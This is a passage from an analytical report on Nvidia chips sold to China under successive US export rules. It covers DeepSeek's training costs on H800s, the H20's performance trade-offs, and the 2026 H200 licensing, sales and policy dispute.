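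Even with the bridges, the cluster became less efficient as more chips worked on the same model. An and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on different numbers of A100s. A training step took 79.6 seconds on 40 chips and 10.7 seconds on 320, which is 93 percent of a perfect eightfold speed-up. On 640 chips it took 6.5 seconds, or 76 percent of a perfect sixteenfold speed-up, so slow connections wasted about a quarter of the capacity. A cluster like this is therefore more useful for many medium-sized jobs than for one very large one.

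The 10,000 A100s have the combined peak speed of about 3,150 H100s, more than that of the 2,048 newer H800s DeepSeek chose for V3, its largest model. But the H800s had faster links and networks, and they can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which A100s don't support.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The technical report lists the chip-hours used in each stage of V3's training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives similar details for R1, a version of the model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a scoring system rewards its better answers.

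| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | about 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: reinforcement learning | about 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| R1: preparation of training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
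| R1 total, with R1-Zero | about 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The GPU hours for R1 are the number of chips multiplied by the running time. Training on 512 H800s took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. Training V3 on all 2,048 chips took about 57 days.

The widely quoted $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. The technical report states that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which change or remove one component to measure its effect. The figure also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek did not rent the chips by the hour. At $280,000 for an eight-chip server, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $72 million, nearly 13 times the stated figure. The network would have added about $9 million, based on Zhao and colleagues' estimated cost per connection. A rent of $2 per chip per hour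 is still a reasonable way to price the run, since it would cover the servers' purchase price in two years.

News reports have often not mentioned these exclusions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that R1's $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the model it builds on. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates of V3's full cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

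The reported chip-hours are more credible than the headline cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training cost to DeepSeek's V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million the company reported. The formulas don't account for failed runs or earlier experiments, so the match supports only the figure for the final run.

Some US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s obtained after the controls began, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, and it confirmed that the chips for R1 had arrived before the restrictions. Press reports have also said that DeepSeek has 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. *Deepseek's Achievements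 and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, calls those reports unsubstantiated. DeepSeek may own more chips than it has described, but V3's published training time doesn't require them.

Better software largely overcame the H800's slow links, but the controls still limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but was the ban on advanced chips.

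### What companies told investors about their stockpiles

Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all had to explain its effects to investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the company had been among the first to order H800s and had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, expected its chip reserve to support improvements to its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for another one or two years. Alibaba cancelled a plan to make its cloud business a separate listed company and blamed the uncertainty caused by the chip rules.

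Baidu's forecast period ended by late 2025. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman still counted Baidu and Alibaba among the leading Chinese developers that relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Lau again told investors in May 2025 that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

These later statements don't show that the 2023 stockpiles were large enough by themselves. Chinese companies went on to buy about 1.5 million H20s, and a company could serve its users with H20s and free its H800s for training. The companies made their forecasts before they had any H20s.

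It is also unclear what it would mean for such a stockpile to run out, since an H800 that has trained one model can train the next. The 116,000 H800s sold to China could supply about a billion chip-hours in a year of continuous work, enough for some 366 training runs the size of V3's or 33 the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. In practice the chips are spread among many owners, and much of their time goes to experiments and serving users. Forecasts like Baidu's are better understood as guesses about how soon rivals' models and growing demand would make the existing chips insufficient.

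### What the chips do now

H800s have been used to serve users as well as to train models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a competing Huawei system, describes how DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 for its customers on H800 clusters. Groups of 32 chips processed requests, and groups of 144 generated the answers one token at a time.

Network speed limits how fast such a group can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the 400-gigabit network cards in DeepSeek's servers cap V3 at about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if computation takes no extra time. In Nvidia's newer GB200 system, where NVLink connects 72 chips directly, the theoretical cap would be about 1,200. An H100 cluster with DeepSeek's network cards would also be capped at about 67, so in this kind of service H800s have little or no disadvantage against H100s but a large one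 against the latest systems.

Other companies have used H800s for reinforcement learning. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, was trained this way on 512 H800s for three weeks, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The training took about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $0.53 million. DeepSeek used the same number of chips for R1. To add reasoning ability to an existing model, each developer used less than half a percent of the H800s sold to China.

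Large owners have tended to reserve their Nvidia chips for training, the work that is hardest to move to Huawei chips. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models for users on Huawei chips and keep their older Nvidia chips for training new models. They attribute this partly to Huawei's software, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented.

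Companies have used older chips for smaller jobs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model before it trained the full-size model on H800s. An and colleagues, who also work at DeepSeek, had described its 10,000-chip A100 cluster a year earlier, though CTV News presents the later report as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s. Companies have published far less about their A800s, which have the A100's speed and memory and are suited to the same kind of work.

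DeepSeek's more recent designs make slow links less of a handicap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that divides a model's experts into small groups, so that chips can compute with one group while data for the next group is still being transferred. The company tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use as software that doesn't combine the two steps.

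*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a rule for how fast the links need to be. Communication causes no delay as long as

*chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes sent per token*

For the larger V4 model, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800's NVLink sends 200 gigabytes per second, which can support about 1,230 trillion operations per second, three times the average speed that DeepSeek's H800s reached when they trained V3. A network card sends 50 gigabytes per second, which can support about 307 trillion, somewhat less than the V3 average. For a model of this design, the network between servers is therefore more limiting than NVLink, which Nvidia slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule.

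## H20 chips sold to China in 2024 and 2025

Nvidia replaced the A800 and H800 within weeks of the October 2023 rule. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November 2023 that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China and would begin mass production within a month. The fastest was the H20, which Nvidia shipped from February 2024. Before the United States began requiring licences in April 2025, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than three times their combined purchases of A100s, A800s and H800s.

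### How the H20 fits under the thresholds

The October 2023 rule has a second tier below the main TPP threshold of 4,800. It covers data center chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres.

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's speed, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The chip is about 1 percent below the first test's TPP threshold and 9 percent below the second test's density threshold. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

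The rule set no limit on memory and no longer limited links between chips, so Nvidia had no reason to cut either. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes per second. Its NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second, the same speed as the H100's and more than twice that of the H800's.

### Why memory speed matters

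A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, with thousands of tokens in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results from the conversation so far. The second phase therefore involves far less arithmetic per byte fetched than the first.

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, uses a simple ratio to show which resource limits a chip:

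*peak operations per second ÷ bytes read from memory per second*

The ratio of arithmetic capacity to memory bandwidth is about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100. If a task needs fewer operations per byte than a chip's ratio, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and faster arithmetic wouldn't help. Liu calculates that a large DeepSeek model needs only about 11 operations per byte when it generates text for 64 users at once. An H20 using 80 percent of its memory bandwidth this way uses just 12 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Processing a prompt takes on the order of 1,000 operations per byte, well above both chips' ratios.

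Liu's figures allow a direct comparison for a hypothetical set of 16 chips running a model with 671 billion one-byte parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token.

- **Processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens.** Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so the prompt takes 2 × 37 billion × 8,192, or about 606 trillion operations. At half of peak speed, 16 H20s need 606 ÷ (16 × 296 × 0.5) = 0.256 seconds. H100s need 0.038 seconds.
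- **Generating the next token for 32 users, each with 8,192 tokens of context.** Each chip reads its 41.9-gigabyte share of the model and 18.4 gigabytes of stored results, 60.3 gigabytes in total. This takes an H20 60.3 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0151 seconds and an H100 0.0180 seconds. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about 0.0015 seconds and can run at the same time.

In training, as in processing a prompt, chips handle many tokens at once. Running at the same share of their peak speed as H800s, H20s would have needed about 17.8 million chip-hours for the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.664 million on H800s.

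| Task | H20 | H100 or H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Process an 8,192-token prompt on 16 chips | 256 milliseconds | 38 milliseconds |
| Generate the next token for 32 users on 16 chips | 15 milliseconds | 18 milliseconds |
| Main training stage of DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips | about 362 days | about 54 days |

The H20 is nearly seven times slower at the first and third tasks and about 19 percent faster at the second. These estimates leave out the time chips spend exchanging data. The training estimate therefore probably overstates the H20's disadvantage somewhat, since slower chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network.

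Memory size also limits how many users a group of chips can serve at once. Liu calculates that 16 H20s have room for about 70 conversations of this length if every chip keeps a copy of the stored results. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would have room for just over 40.

Developers can still use H20s for training. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating the model's attempted answers, which suits an H20. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group trained language models of up to about 300 billion parameters without relying on premium chips. A developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, but this requires more servers, networking and electricity.

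### Measured performance and the limits of H100e

The H20 compares less favourably in measurements on working systems than in the calculation for 32 users. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 prompt tokens per second or generated 5,700 tokens per second. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, a group that works on open-source AI software, reports 52,300 prompt tokens and 22,300 generated tokens per second for an H100 server. The H20 server achieved 32 percent of the H100 server's speed on prompts and 26 percent on generation.

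The two tests ran under different conditions. LMSYS used prompts half as long and spread its work over 12 servers, while Ant Group generated text on pairs of servers and had to meet limits on response time. These differences probably lowered the H20's figures, but the H100 also has a real advantage on busy systems. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the model's parameters once for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per byte read, until its arithmetic speed limits its output.

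In one experiment, Ant Group engineers had their system guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which takes more arithmetic but fewer reads from memory. Guessing further ahead raised speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one user per chip, but cut total speed from 675 to 554 with 32 users per chip, because the H20 had no arithmetic capacity to spare.

How much computing power the 1.5 million H20s represent depends heavily on the yardstick:

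| Yardstick | One H20 in H100s | All H20s sold to China, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of H100e | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Text generation, Ant Group and LMSYS servers | 0.26 | about 380,000 |
| Prompt processing, Ant Group and LMSYS servers | 0.32 | about 470,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | about 1.8 million |

The first row is a reasonable guide to training capacity. For running models, the measured rows are a better starting point, and the last row is close to an upper limit for chips that each serve only a few users. Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. That estimate and ChinaTalk's similar judgement are consistent with the last row, but they are too high for a company that serves as many users as possible on each chip.

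H100e also doesn't account for memory and bandwidth in other chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, even though it has more memory (141 gigabytes) and bandwidth (4,800 gigabytes per second). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H200 at $30,000 to $35,000 and the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so buyers pay about $5,000 more for the extra memory and bandwidth.

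### The licence requirement of April 2025

Demand for the H20 rose sharply in early 2025. DeepSeek had released its V3 and R1 models for anyone to download, and companies needed chips to run them. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their orders.

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to export H20s to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks (2025), the government required the licence because the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China." The concern arose from the H20's fast links, which make it practical to combine thousands of slow chips into a powerful system. In the Reuters story, the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent had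 already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that this very likely broke existing US limits on supercomputers. It suspected the same of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and for parts it had agreed to buy. It later recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. According to Nvidia (2025), the requirement stopped another $2.5 billion of H20 shipments that quarter, on top of the $4.6 billion already sold, and the company expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. At $12,000 a chip, the $10.5 billion in lost sales equals about 875,000 H20s, more than half the 1.5 million that China had already received.

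Nvidia sold some of the leftover stock elsewhere. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that an unrestricted customer outside China had bought about $650 million of H20s between May and July. At $12,000 each, that is about 54,000 chips, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate of 42,000.

### The US reversal and China's restrictions

In July 2025 the US government promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August it issued some for certain Chinese customers. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, but by late August the government had not published a regulation implementing it.

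Kress said on 27 August that Nvidia had shipped nothing under the licences, but that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts total H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. At $12,000 per chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of the number sold before the ban. The government's 15 percent share would have come to $9 million.

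By then the main obstacle to H20 sales was the Chinese government. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained hidden ways to control them remotely. By October, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to make companies adopt Chinese chips. IFP suggested that they may also have wanted to pressure the US government to approve the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with more than 12 times the H20's computing power.

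Nvidia's sales figures don't distinguish the effect of the Chinese restrictions from that of competition, but the timing suggests that the restrictions mattered more. In August, Nvidia still thought billions of dollars of sales were possible, and Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to have filled so large a gap in supply by October. IFP argued that Chinese chipmakers could not meet domestic demand, and expected Beijing to lift or narrow the restrictions soon. A year after the reversal, Nvidia's forecast for August to October 2026 still included no data center computing revenue from China, although the US government had by then also licensed some H200s for Chinese buyers.

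Nvidia sold almost all of China's H20 chips before April 2025. The US government then ended the trade, and the Chinese government largely kept it from restarting.

### Buyers and current use

No public list shows how the 1.5 million chips are divided among their owners. Confirmed users include Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues, whose team runs all of Ant Group's AI models for users, say that the wide availability of H20s let the company operate clusters "at very large scale". The team offers three levels of service, which limit the time per generated token to 70, 50 or 30 milliseconds. Each chip yields 423 tokens per second at the fastest level and 714 at the slowest, so a company can trade speed for capacity on the same hardware.

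Some installations are much smaller. Liu, who works for the insurer Taikang, analyses a cluster of 16 H20s that serves DeepSeek-V3.2. The chips in its two servers are worth about $190,000, which many ordinary businesses could afford. H20s probably have far more owners than H800s, which are most useful to the few companies that train large models.

In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* described H20s as still widely deployed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and came out after Nvidia had stopped selling H20s in volume. The model suits newer chips that can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H20 can't. The engineers stored most of the parameters in 4-bit form to save memory but calculated with 8-bit numbers. They generated text on H20s with 141 gigabytes of memory and processed prompts on H20s with 96 gigabytes.

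With a single user, a server with eight of the larger H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second. The corresponding figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 384, only 1.42 times as high, although the B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used. This test shows the H20 at its best because serving one user takes little arithmetic. The H20 is weaker on long prompts. Even four servers working together took 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of a million tokens.

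Software has also made the existing chips more productive. LMSYS reports that a series of improvements raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second, with 32 users per chip and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. An owner who adopted all of them would gain as much capacity for that work as from doubling its number of H20s, without importing more chips.

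## Hopper chips licensed for Chinese buyers in 2026

After the H20 trade collapsed, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese companies the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Nvidia sold them roughly 80,000 to 96,000 licensed Hopper chips in the quarter from late July to late October 2026, but had stopped shipping by mid-November.

### The January 2026 licensing policy

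President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025 and announced in December that he was changing the policy. Nvidia could now sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's MI325X.

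The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny such applications. They now judge each one individually if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert chip factories from production for American users;
- total shipments of that chip model to China, measured in computing power, will not exceed 50 percent of the shipments to US customers since its launch;
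- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them over a network;
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to users that the application did not disclose;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, or a sample of it, to confirm the chips' specifications.

The exporter must also list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Nvidia sold the A800s, H800s and nearly all the H20s without licences, so their buyers accepted no such conditions. The rules put H200 buyers under closer supervision than the owners of any earlier cohort, but much of that supervision depends on the buyers' own procedures. The bureau promises to check the certifications routinely.

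The cap limits Chinese purchases of the H200 to 50 percent of American purchases of the same chip. American companies also buy large numbers of newer chips that China can't buy, so the cap doesn't set a ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

### The 25 percent charge

Legally, the charge is an import tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that it applies to certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new licensing policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip for a Chinese customer therefore goes first to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests the shipment, and then to China.

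Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the US government doesn't allow this for its 25% tariff on certain semiconductors, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

If the declared import value equals the sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be about $600 million, compared with about $9 million due on licensed H20 sales.

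### Chips approved and chips admitted

News reports give very different numbers for the size of this trade. Some are for chips the US government approved, some for chips the Chinese government let in, and some for chips Nvidia delivered.

The largest numbers come from licence records that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published two days after Nvidia disclosed the halt. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu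 and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

A licence doesn't oblige anyone to complete a sale, and the cap could also have prevented some approved sales. To ship 879,000 H200s, Nvidia would first have had to sell about 1.76 million of them to American customers, equal to 44 percent of all the H100s and H200s it had shipped outside China by October 2025.

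The Chinese government was a bigger obstacle. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible, although more buyers had licences. The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could receive limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, and that total approvals might stay below 200,000.

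The first shipments reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That allowance is lower than the committee's figure for Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* specified that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

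Chinese buyers could not easily take the chips elsewhere. The January policy eased exports only to users located in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, the bureau would still presume that it should deny the license, and the November 2026 rule tightened controls there further. Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, was one of the few places outside the mainland where a Chinese company could lawfully receive H200s under the new policy.

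About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would draw up to about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

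| Quantity | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chips in US licence applications | 3.4 million |
| Chips the US approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 879,000 |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s China might admit, as reported in July 2026 | possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Licensed Hopper chips Nvidia sold, late July to late October 2026 | about 80,000 to 96,000 |
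| H200s that several large companies had obtained | about 10,000 each |

### Nvidia's sales and the halt

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, gave the only official sales figure on 17 November. According to another Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, although its forecast had assumed no such sales. These sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for the quarter.

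Dividing the revenue by a price gives the approximate number of chips:

| Assumed revenue per chip | Reason for the assumption | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Jensen Huang's average for Hopper chips | 96,000 |
| $30,000 | Lower end of H200 list prices | 80,000 |
| $35,000 | Upper end of H200 list prices, or a chip's share of a complete server | 69,000 |
| $37,500 | $30,000 plus a 25 percent charge that Nvidia passed on | 64,000 |

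The tariff affects the estimated number of chips only if Nvidia added it to the price rather than paying it out of its profit margin. The mix of products could matter more, because "Hopper" also covers the H20. At $12,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 83,000 H20s, with the computing power of only 12,500 H100s. But Beijing had discouraged H20 purchases, and reports of deliveries in this period concerned H200s, so H20s probably made up little of the revenue.

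Sales in other quarters are unlikely to add much. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, less than two weeks before the quarter began. Any chips Nvidia shipped between 25 October and the halt would count towards the next quarter, but its forecast for that quarter again included no data center computing revenue from China. The estimate excludes AMD's licensed sales.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, at least six times as much. Nvidia or an intermediary may still have owned most of them, or the two unnamed sources may have overestimated the number. Nvidia's revenue is the better guide to what Chinese customers had bought, but some of the chips it covers may also have been waiting in Hong Kong, because Nvidia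 records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer.

Kress didn't say why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether it would resume. The most likely reason is China's import restrictions, since Nvidia had little to gain from adding to a stock that its customers could not bring into the mainland. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, because in late October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That was only an offer, but EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) also reports a university tender result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $67,000.

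Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, they will outnumber the H20s two to one.

### Comparison with the H800 and H20 cohorts

An H200 counts as one H100e, and so does an H800. The comparison below assumes that all the licensed Hopper chips were H200s.

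| | H800s, 2022–2023 | H20s, 2024–2025 | Licensed Hopper chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 116,000 | 1.5 million | 80,000–96,000 |
| H100e | 116,000 | 224,000 | 80,000–96,000 |
| Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | about 380,000 | about 6 million | 380,000–460,000 |

Together, the 2026 chips have 69 to 83 percent of the H800s' total computing power. Their combined memory bandwidth is at least as high, and Nvidia did not slow the links between them. For large training runs, they may be nearly as useful as all the H800s. They would add 17 to 21 percent to the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had already bought lawfully.

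If the Hong Kong stockpile holds the reported 600,000 H200s and Beijing allows them into the mainland, they would more than double the computing power of China's lawful purchases.

### The dispute over selling Hopper chips

The US government presented the sales mainly as an economic benefit. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

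Huang, who had resigned in November and soon returned as Nvidia's chief executive, argued in written testimony to the Senate on 3 December that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) had reported his warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market. Huawei could use the income from that market to improve its chips and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad.

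IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) argued against sales just before the government approved them. It estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 exports would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on Chinese demand and on how much American companies use the fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

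IFP also argued that China could use H200s to match American training clusters for about 50 percent more, and that Beijing would probably pay part of the difference. Making more Hopper chips could leave fewer Blackwells for American buyers, because both need the same scarce memory and factory capacity. The January rule forbids sales that would delay American orders or divert factory capacity, but it doesn't mention the supply of memory.

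The 50 percent cap is the government's best response to IFP's most alarming numbers, because IFP assumed unlimited exports. Nvidia's actual sales were also far too small to have the effect IFP calculated. But the Chinese government was much of the reason sales were so low, since the US government had approved about ten times as many chips as Nvidia sold.

The two sides disagree most about whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's total. Huang's argument about a protected market is strongest if Chinese companies would otherwise buy more from Huawei. IFP replied that Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand. It estimated China's AI chip output at 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026, and noted that Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 before late 2027. While that shortage lasts, each imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power.

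IFP also expected Beijing to protect Huawei's market whatever the United States did, and the events of 2026 support that view. Chinese officials limited H200 imports even though American licences were available, and they steered companies towards domestic chips for inference. Huawei got much of the protection that Huang hoped the sales would prevent. However, IFP wrongly expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, because Beijing had not yet restricted them when IFP made its forecast.

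Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and the United States might keep some influence over companies that depend on those chips. But IFP pointed out that Chinese developers still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips three years after the controls began, which suggests their dependence on Nvidia doesn't end quickly when sales stop.

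Some critics object to the buyers as well as the numbers. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and argued that Americans of both parties oppose letting the Chinese military use American AI technology (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The licence conditions exclude military users, but four companies on the Pentagon's list still received approval.

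## Chips already in other countries when the rules reached them

Three of the control rounds also covered countries other than China, and each time some chips had already arrived there lawfully. The documented Russian and Gulf purchases total a few thousand chips each. Southeast Asia has far more, and Chinese companies use many of those chips remotely.

### Russia and the Gulf

Russia had only a few large AI machines when the August 2022 letters restricted the A100. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, listed four big A100 systems under Russia in November 2021. Three belonged to the internet company Yandex and had 1,592, 1,088 and 1,096 A100s. The fourth, Christofari Neo, belonged to the bank Sber and had 792. Together they had 4,568 chips, or about 1,440 H100e, less than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. The true total was higher, because owners of smaller or private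 clusters don't submit them to the ranking. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, so the letters changed little there.

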